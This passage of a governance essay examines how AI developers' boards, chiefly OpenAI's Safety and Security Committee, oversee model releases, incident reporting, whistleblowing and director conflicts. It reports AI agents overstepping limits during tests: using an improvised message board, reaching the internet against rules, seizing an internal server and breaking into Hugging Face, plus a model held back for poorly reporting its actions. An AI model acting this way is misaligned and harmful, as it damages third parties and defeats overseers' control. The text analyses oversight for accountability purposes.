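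OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had promised to update the framework before it reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without having made the update, and improvised its protections, which included isolated testing and tighter network access. OpenAI could answer that it specified safeguards outside the framework. This may satisfy the halt rule, which doesn't say where they must appear, but it doesn't excuse the missing update. Standards that a company writes while a finished model is awaiting release are also less convincing than standards it wrote a year earlier, because the company knows which standards the model would pass.

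Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and authorisation, or for how it told users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also said that a model that sticks closely to its limits may give up too soon when a task gets difficult. The new version had become less prone to giving up too soon.

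OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the better evidence in the company's favour. It gave up sales of a finished product because of how the model behaved, without announcing that the model had crossed a new danger threshold. In mid-November OpenAI still listed Astra among the models it was holding back.

The public record doesn't show what the directors did at any of these points. Jain spoke for the company, and CBS News' account mentions neither the board nor the SSC. The committee may have demanded that OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1, or it may have learned of a decision that managers had already made. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that the SSC had the final say over Astra's release. It also reported that Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.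 Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when the committee has used its authority and to publish the 2024 resolution that defines it, neither of which would expose a trade secret.

### Executives can rewrite the rules

Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework go through the same process as a launch. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The people the framework restrains can therefore loosen it on the advice of a group they appointed. The 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion as a category and gave lower priority to safety drills. OpenAI explained both changes, and they may have been sensible, but no one outside management had to agree to them.

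Executives also control the staff who do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Whichever account is correct, managers would decide on such a reorganisation, and it could affect the quality of the tests without any change to the framework.

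Paragraph 11 of the memorandum partly solves the problem, since the SSC can halt a release even if the framework allows it. If managers raised every threshold, the committee would keep this power but might not know when to use it. A part-time committee without its own technical staff learns which models deserve attention largely from the tests and thresholds that managers have chosen.

Requiring the board to approve changes to the safety policy would help, but probably only modestly. Anthropic's policy had this requirement, and the company still dropped its pledge to pause. Directors who hear mainly from executives will often accept their reasons, some of which will be good. A waiting period might help more. If a loosened rule could not apply to models already in training, a developer could not rewrite the standard to fit a model that was about to fail it.

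### Approval comes late

The framework requires its main tests before deployment, and Kolter described a "final review". By then the company has paid for the training, and customers may be expecting the product.

A company gives up more money by cancelling a model after training than before. If a model costs $3 billion to train and should bring in $5 billion, cancelling it before training gives up a profit of $2 billion. Cancelling it afterwards gives up the full $5 billion, because the $3 billion has already been spent. The danger is the same in both cases, but a board that balances money against safety would need it to look two and a half times as bad before cancelling the finished model.

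The SSC's members should be immune to this because they are allowed to consider only the mission, but the managers who prepare papers for them are not. When so much depends on a doubtful result, managers may honestly describe it more hopefully. A late review also tends to limit the committee to asking for a delay or an extra safeguard, when the better decision might have been to train a different model.

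OpenAI has moved some checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. This should catch some problems while they are still easy to fix. The directors' role is vague, however. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so managers can decide that a particular model doesn't need either.

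### Training and internal use

Release rules don't prevent harm that a model causes before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. Nobody had asked to release them, so even a perfect approval process for releases would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI agents that only employees use if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model at the High threshold in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. But no one can tell which threshold a model has crossed until it has been through some training and testing, and it may already be dangerous by then.

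The rules for self-improvement have a different gap, which is that they set no condition for large-scale internal use like the one for cybersecurity. The framework's guidelines call only for strong security controls when a model reaches the High threshold. Christiano, who joined the SSC in September 2026, warns that automated AI research could make capabilities grow very fast and lead to an irreversible loss of control. OpenAI would have good reason to use a model at that threshold heavily in its own research, so this could all happen before any customer used the model.

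It is unclear whether the SSC could stop a training run. Paragraph 9 suggests that it could, because the committee oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment" and has a right to approve related actions. Paragraph 11 leaves more doubt, because the phrase "up to and including halting the release" makes a halted release sound like the strongest measure available, and stopping a run that might have cost billions of dollars is arguably a stronger one. The committee would do well to settle this with the company before it wants to intervene, since a dispute over the contract's meaning could easily last longer than the training.

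OpenAI has tightened its practices since July. It now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment so that staff can find the weak points first. These look like real improvements, and they directly address what went wrong, but management made these changes and can reverse them.

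### A mandatory safety committee

So far OpenAI and Anthropic have designed their own procedures. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states make one part of these procedures compulsory by amending their corporate law to require a board committee on AI safety at every AI startup. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety from universities, AI laboratories or private companies. It would keep up with the technology's risks, recommend a system of safety rules to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding managers to the rules.

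Fan and Nguyen base their case largely on OpenAI's history. Several safety researchers had left the company by May 2024, some because they thought it had ignored their concerns, and Fan and Nguyen conclude that putting a nonprofit in charge of a company had not worked. They compare the committee they propose to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They admit it would cost startups money, but think the danger justifies the expense.

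The comparison is weaker than it looks because the cited federal rule mostly requires companies to disclose whether they have these committees and whether the members are independent. The requirement to have them comes largely from stock exchange rules, which contain exemptions such as the one Anthropic used for its nominating committee. A safety committee requirement with similar exemptions might not bind the companies that matter most.

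The best part of the proposal is its requirement for expertise. Anthropic's safety and risk committee, whose only members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, would have been one member short of the proposed minimum, and neither man is an expert in AI safety. Both may still be good at supervising risky work, and Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, has experience with regulatory approval. The SSC, with Kolter and Christiano, comes much closer to meeting the proposal's requirements.

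Independent experts would be hard to find, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or depend on one for research money. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents startup investors, could publish a list of candidates. That would be an odd choice, because the people on the list may have to make decisions that go against investors' interests.

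The larger problem is that Fan and Nguyen's committee has too little power. It reviews and recommends, and they do not mention a right to stop a release. It could usefully have ordered an audit of OpenAI's test environments before the Hugging Face attack, but it could only have advised the board about Astra in September. Fan and Nguyen also want boards to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", whereas the SSC must ignore shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI would lose a lot if it replaced its present committee with this one.

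The proposal would do more for a developer that has no safety committee. Even among those developers, a law for "startups" would not cover Google and Meta, and might no longer cover Anthropic now that it is publicly listed. A company that disliked one state's law could also reincorporate in another state. A federal rule based on what a model can do would avoid both problems. It should give the committee its own technical staff and require its approval for the largest training runs as well as for releases. It should also require the company to publish how many models the committee reviewed and how many it delayed each year, so that outsiders could judge whether the number of delays was high.

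## How warnings reach the directors

Most directors of an AI developer have another job, and they know the company mainly through papers its managers write. American directors typically spend around 250 hours a year on each board, or five hours a week. The executives they supervise work there full time, set most of the agenda and know which test results came out badly. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) independent of management in September 2024, Peters reported for The Verge that "company leadership" would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore gets much of its information from the people whose decisions it checks.

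Directors may not hear a warning because an executive withholds information, as Helen Toner accused Sam Altman of doing to the 2023 board, or because the warning gets lost on the way up. For example, a tester may be unsure what a strange result means, a team leader may list it among ten others, and a vice-president with half a page to fill may leave it out. If a warning has to pass through four people and each passes it on intact 80% of the time, it reaches the board only 41% of the time. If the tester also has a direct line to a director that works 80% of the time, and the two routes fail independently, the chance rises to 88%. If both routes run through the same executive's office, they don't fail independently, and the second adds very little.

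### Five routes to the board

| Route | How it works | Where a warning can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management reports | Executives summarise results and incidents in the board's papers | With anyone between the testers and the board |
| Safety officer | One named person watches the safety rules and updates directors | With the officer, who may also want the launch |
| Internal audit | Employees outside the chain of command check the company's procedures and report to the board | In areas the auditors never thought to examine |
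| Staff complaints | An employee writes to an executive, a director or a confidential hotline | With an executive who ignores it, or an employee who is afraid to write |
| Outside disclosure | A victim, researcher, journalist or regulator raises the problem | It often arrives after the harm |

Reports from management do alert directors when the problem is obvious. After a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, executives told board members and staff but not the public or federal law enforcement, according to Newser.

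Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the board regularly on serious cases. Staff could take a complaint about the officer to a director instead. Anthropic had just given the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models far better than an ordinary compliance officer would, but a junior researcher might hesitate to tell a founder that his company was breaking its own rules.

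### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they decided or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled July's events |
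| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that an internal server had an intruder with administrator's powers | They took the server offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | They resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
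| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A new alarm went off inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators matched their evidence with Hugging Face's | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

OpenAI recognised what had happened about eight weeks after the first sign. The inquiry of 17 July is the most revealing entry because OpenAI was still treating itself as a possible victim four days after the attack ended.

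The decision to resume on 7 July was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Staff had closed the weakness they knew about and told the software's maker. But repairing the server didn't solve the larger problem, which was that the models kept looking for ways out. OpenAI admits that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer rebuilds a compromised machine, but a researcher who studies misaligned models might have asked whether to run those models again at all. Nobody seems to have shown the May sighting, the June alarm and the July crash to one person who could ask that question.

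OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its post than in its technical report. In the report, it writes that early signals "could have" led to a faster response. In the post, it writes that they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in passing on warnings contributed to the incident.

Executives had also received a more general warning. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI says it takes all such concerns seriously. If the account is right, the warning reached top executives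 but not the board. The mission-only rule would have required directors to set aside the money at stake in a late launch, but it didn't apply to the executives who answered the emails.

### When did the SSC find out?

The earliest public sign that the committee knew anything came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review.

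Nobody at OpenAI knew of the breach before 20 July, so the SSC can't have heard about it earlier. It could have heard about the June alarm, the compromised server or the plan to resume testing, but Not For Private Gain wrote in September that outsiders still did not know whether it had. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a few dates. Testing restarted only two days after the intruder was discovered, so managers would have had to phone the part-time committee urgently. If they did, the committee shares responsibility for resuming. If they didn't, the committee had no chance to use its authority over safety on a decision that turned out to matter more than most product launches.

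Independent investigators could not settle the question. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out every earlier warning, and it ends a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. Their 91-page analysis is mostly about how the agents behaved. Most of what the public knows about the human decisions comes from OpenAI's own account and from what employees have told reporters.

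OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern upwards, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alarms, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June a test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. It is probably the most valuable of the changes, and it would be stronger if alarms above a certain severity also had to go to the SSC's chair within a day and the test stayed off until the committee answered.

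Anthropic's leaders also found out late. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, the company disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests going back to April. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to staff accidentally leaving models without a sealed test environment, and calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. DT Next reports that the companies did not know about the attacks when they happened. It is not clear when Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust heard about them. The comparison suggests that a different board structure did little to speed up the news, since a manager had to learn what was in the test logs before any director could act.

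### The legal duty to have a reporting system

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore what they learn from it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Breaking it counts as disloyalty, so a company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for it, as it can for simple carelessness. But the plaintiff has to show bad faith, and for two decades plaintiffs nearly always lost.

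In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a stockholder's lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, which a lower court had dismissed. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made almost nothing but ice cream, had recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak killed three people. It closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report such findings. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court answered that this was evidence of managers' work on food safety, but not of any effort by the board to oversee it. The parties later settled for $60 million.

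In the Boeing case (2021), Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed stockholders to pursue the directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way to hear about employees' safety concerns. After the first crash, the directors relied on management's assurances and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. The company also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns and to add a director with experience in safety or engineering.

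Both cases settled, so neither court decided after a trial that the directors had broken their duty. But the cases changed what careful boards do, because a company that depends on one dangerous product now has good reason to put that product's safety on the board's agenda.

OpenAI's directors would have a better defence than Blue Bell's or Boeing's because OpenAI has a safety committee that meets, and the committee's chair has testified that it delayed two models. A plaintiff would probably have to show that directors knew of a specific warning and ignored it, which is hard if the warning never reached them. A board can therefore satisfy the law with a reporting system that looks adequate but works badly.

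The Caremark duty is also mainly about obeying the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The full board had allegedly gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity, but the directors had broken no law, and the court did not consider poor oversight of a business risk to be bad faith. Few laws govern how AI developers run their tests, so the duty will probably constrain their directors more as legislators pass more such laws.

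Executives have a matching duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers must report upwards any serious warning signs in their own area of responsibility. In principle, the duty applies to an executive who ignores an alarming email about safety, though a plaintiff would again need to prove bad faith.

### Staff who work for the committee

The simplest remedy is to give the SSC its own staff. Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum entitles the Foundation to staff and resources from OpenAI Group at no charge. The paragraph puts the obligation on the company, although *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company a year after the agreement, describes it as the Foundation's duty to staff the committee properly. The committee could get a great deal of help under this paragraph, but much less if it doesn't ask.

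Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point. The contract behind paragraph 13 is unpublished, so the group based its rating on the absence of visible hires. It has asked OpenAI for figures on money, staff and access to models.

Three or four engineers reporting to Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, could quickly be useful. They would have access to the company's incident log and raw test results, and would attend meetings of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the executives. They would also add a page to each paper that managers send the committee. On 5 July, one of them might have read that an agent had taken over an internal server and phoned Kolter before the restart. They would also sort the alarms, because directors with five hours a week can't read hundreds of them.

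The evidence that this would help is indirect. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee can delay a model just by asking for data, and staff would let it ask better questions. A weakness of paragraph 13 is that the company supplies the staff. An engineer on loan from OpenAI still needs a good review from an OpenAI manager and may own OpenAI shares. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring the staff itself. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about half of its 2025 grants and roughly 0.01% of its nearly $200 billion stake.

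When Paul Christiano joined, the committee gained a second member who can judge test results himself, though only if he sees them. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on risk management at AI companies, suggested in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) that developers adopt a framework used in banking and other industries. The teams that build and test models form the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in safety, security and compliance form the second line, which sets the rules and checks that the teams follow them. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether the other two are doing their jobs, and they report to the board.

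The model is mainly meant to ensure that someone is responsible for each risk. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents doing something forbidden, but the people who would later have to judge the danger did not understand what the team had seen. If the team had known exactly whom to tell, and that person had been required to write down a decision, the responders of 27 June and 5 July would have had a record of the earlier sighting.

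Schuett developed the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees, but their independence comes from answering to the board or its audit committee, which ideally appoints their head, approves the work plan and sets the pay. They might take 20 alarms from the last three months and trace who saw each one, who judged it and when a senior person heard about it. If six of the 20 had stopped with on-call staff, the directors would learn this from someone whose salary didn't depend on the head of security. The auditors would not decide whether a model is dangerous. Schuett also proposes that they act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

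Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found that companies with better internal audit had less misconduct by managers. This doesn't prove that the auditors prevented misconduct, because well-run companies may hire better auditors. The misconduct studied also had little to do with AI testing. Critics of the three lines point out that many banks had them before the 2008 financial crisis. People in each line can become less careful because they trust the next line to catch problems. Few people can audit a frontier laboratory, and a three-month audit would not have caught a problem that grew from late May to early July unless the auditors had found the weak reporting earlier. Schuett himself presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

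The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and then withdrew it. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but Not For Private Gain reported finding no public confirmation in September that the committee existed. Auditors at OpenAI should probably also send their safety findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), since nearly every member of the company's board has to consider profit in most decisions that aren't about safety.

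### Talking to the safety staff directly

Directors can also meet the people who run the tests without executives in the room, as audit committees already do with accountants. A private meeting every few months takes little time, and it lets directors ask the researchers what they would have put in the board papers if they had written them. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. Directors should talk to anyone who leaves a post like that, ideally before the last day.

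Some of this contact already happens at OpenAI. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, states that Mikita Balesni had discussed his work on cross-company safety commitments with board members and top executives. Such informal access depends on whom a director happens to know and whether both sides still feel free to talk. Directors who rely on it may also hear mostly from the most confident researchers, who are not always right.

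### Protected whistleblowing

An employee who has tried every ordinary route may bypass management. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

California's SB 53, which has protected some of these employees since January 2026, provides the only route in American law for an AI safety warning to get past the executives to the board. It bars a developer from punishing staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors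 at least every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director isn't shared with that person.

It has gaps, though. Catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and the team that saw agents using a message board in late May could hardly have claimed to foresee that. Reports are also delivered only quarterly, so one filed in late May might have reached directors in August, after the attack.

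Studies of other companies support internal hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose staff used such systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. A large number of complaints may therefore be a healthy sign. But employees who report wrongdoing can suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined frauds at large American companies and found that 82% of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

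OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is hard to judge from outside. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still making up its rules on sharing information with outsiders, that they acted in good faith, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what they described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if every dismissal was fair, researchers who can't tell what they are allowed to share will probably say less, and the directors will then hear less.

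The SSC could hire an outside lawyer to read the file and publish only the conclusion. For future cases, OpenAI could agree not to dismiss a safety researcher until that lawyer had seen the reasons. The rule should set a short deadline for the lawyer's review, so that it doesn't protect somebody who is leaking secrets.

### When the warning comes from outside

OpenAI learned more from Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July than it had from any of its own channels by then. But outsiders can't always get through to the company. DT Next reports that the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies digital security, found a flaw in September that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats. Its report sat in OpenAI's official system until one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at the company.

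OpenAI now publishes more about its own failures. In September it disclosed six further incidents, some of which it had discovered nearly four months earlier, on 25 May (Financial Express, *Self-generated prompts & deception*). At the same time, it announced a process that lets any employee flag an incident. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*). These public deadlines also help directors, because they give managers a reason to brief the board first. But the company's own safety and alignment teams review each case, and larger investigations have no fixed deadline. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

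European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty applies once a model is on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the July attack was never released. Directors are also least likely to hear from customers about incidents with unreleased models, so they depend most on internal reporting to learn of them.

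## Conflicts of interest and overlapping boards

Directors who hear a warning in time may still handle it badly if the decision affects another office they hold, a business they have invested in, or the person who brought them onto the board. OpenAI has all three conflicts. Anthropic has largely avoided conflicts between offices, but two founders and an investor sit on its board, and one of those founders helps choose directors.

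### How a tie bends judgment

Someone who sits on two boards owes loyalty to both organisations, even when they are negotiating with each other. The leading Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). A conglomerate called Signal owned just over half of UOP, an engineering company, and wanted to buy the rest. Two men on both boards used UOP's data to work out that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP's other shareholders, and that holding two directorships does not reduce a director's duty to either company.

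A director's stake in a supplier creates a simpler conflict. If a director owns a tenth of the supplier and none of the buyer, every $100 million that the buyer overpays is worth about $10 million to that director. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, his investments in OpenAI's suppliers create a stronger conflict than they would for a founder with a large shareholding, who would lose money if the company overpaid.

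A director's gratitude to an executive is a conflict of interest that is hard to measure. The Blue Bell ice cream case depended partly on whether a retired executive on the board could decide fairly whether to sue the chief executive. The chief executive's family had given the director his career and had led a campaign to name a college building after him. The court would not presume that he could be impartial, even though he had once voted to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive, both of which the chief executive held.

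Only one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, Adam D'Angelo, is still on the board. All the other outside directors joined after the dismissal. They don't formally owe Altman their seats, because the Foundation's board chooses its own members and he has only one vote on it. But the board is unlikely to have recruited anyone who thought Altman should be removed.

### How many votes are left

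A director with a conflict usually recuses themselves by disclosing the interest, leaving the room while the others discuss the matter, and not voting. A careful company also stops sending them papers about it. This works well when only one or two directors have the conflict. If two of OpenAI Group's nine directors had invested in a supplier, the other seven could decide on the supplier's contract.

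Recusal works much less well when the Foundation deals with the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board in autumn 2026, all of whom except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board.

| Body | Directors | On both boards | On the Foundation's board only | Votes left if dual directors recuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation board | 11 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
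| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI Group board | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the SSC are less certain. When Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI listed Altman, D'Angelo, Bret Taylor, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other directors on the committee. Altman and Taylor left it the next month. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the others have stayed and that Christiano is the only addition.

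Delaware boards normally need a majority of their directors at a meeting. For the Foundation that means six people, so Kolter and Christiano, the only two directors who serve nowhere else at OpenAI, could not hold one alone. Directors with a conflict can attend to make up the number without voting. The Foundation could also use section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which since 2025 has let a board on which most directors have a conflict send the decision to a committee of at least two who have none. Kolter and Christiano could form that committee, but no decision would pass if they disagreed. Until September 2026 the Foundation had only one director who served nowhere else at OpenAI, so it could have formed such a committee only by treating a dual director as disinterested.

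The Foundation must decide how much staff and computing power it needs from the company for free, whether its own shares should go to the US government, and whether to accept weaker Class N rights in a stock-market listing. In each case, nine of its 11 directors would be on both sides of the negotiation.

The overlap does less harm on safety questions, at least legally, because the mission-only rule gives a director who sits on both boards the same duty on each. But the rule doesn't prevent gratitude from influencing that director's decisions.

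OpenAI has not said whether or how often dual directors step aside. Not For Private Gain has asked it to describe when the directors' two loyalties clashed and what they decided, and to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. Paragraph 21 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires dual directors to take annual training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer give the training, so an employee of the company helps train the people who oversee it. Training would help a director who had not noticed a conflict, but it probably would not have helped Signal's two directors, who presumably knew about theirs.

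### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he votes only on the Foundation's board and the SSC, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This arrangement is sensible because he can hear the company directors' discussions and ask questions without taking on their duty to stockholders.

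He also works for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. In that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations protects OpenAI's rivals, since a director of OpenAI could otherwise examine their unreleased models. But it also keeps one of the government's most knowledgeable people out of some of the centre's main work. The Foundation's announcement lists no recusals on OpenAI's side, such as from any SSC discussion of a dispute with the Commerce Department. It also doesn't cover whether he still has any equity from his earlier job at the company.

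Christiano seems willing to displease his new colleagues. In a statement published the same day, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also found it encouraging that the other directors and OpenAI's leaders took these issues seriously. A director with an independent temperament can still have ties, but that temperament is probably harder to recruit for than a lack of ties.

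The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Whether the appointment meets California's condition depends on the word "current." Paragraph 10 keeps the SSC's chair off the company's board, and paragraph 14 adds that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" meant a director at the deadline. If it meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, he does not count, and OpenAI should have moved one of its existing directors off the company's board.

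The *Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls this the bare minimum. Moving an existing director would have left eight dual directors out of ten instead of nine out of eleven, a small difference. The attorneys general probably care more about the number of separate directors than about when they joined.

### Stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The *Report Card* lists several business interests, which it attributes to evidence disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*:

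- Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company from which OpenAI has discussed buying power.
- Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

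The campaign estimates Altman's holdings at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These figures come from critics, and private companies such as Helion are hard to value.

The campaign calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", but the stakes alone can't establish that. Early technology investors often own parts of each other's suppliers, and Cerebras may have made the best offer. Judging the contract would require knowing who negotiated it, who voted on it and what other chip makers were asking. The *Report Card* doesn't settle these questions, but it notes that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

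OpenAI's defence has been disclosure and recusal. When The Wall Street Journal examined Altman's investments in 2024, Taylor said that Altman had been open about them and had followed the company's policies, and the newspaper reported that Altman had stayed out of the talks with Helion. Taylor's answer predates the Cerebras contract. Recusal is also only partly reassuring, because the staff who negotiate with Helion in Altman's absence still work for him and know what he owns. It works better if the negotiators report to an independent director until the deal is done.

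D'Angelo's case deserves a little more attention than it has had. If he is still on the SSC, he helps decide whether OpenAI must slow down for safety reasons, and slower training would reduce its need for chips. His stake in Cerebras may be too small to matter, but OpenAI could easily disclose its size.

The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 each run a bank that is an OpenAI customer. David Vélez runs Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and Robin Vince runs BNY, an American bank. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Being a customer seems a less serious conflict than owning a supplier. A bank wants low prices and early access to new models, but it also has good reason to want models that don't break into other companies' computers.

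### Who counts as independent

Whether these directors count as independent depends on the test.

| Test | Who applies it | What rules a director out |
| --- | --- | --- |
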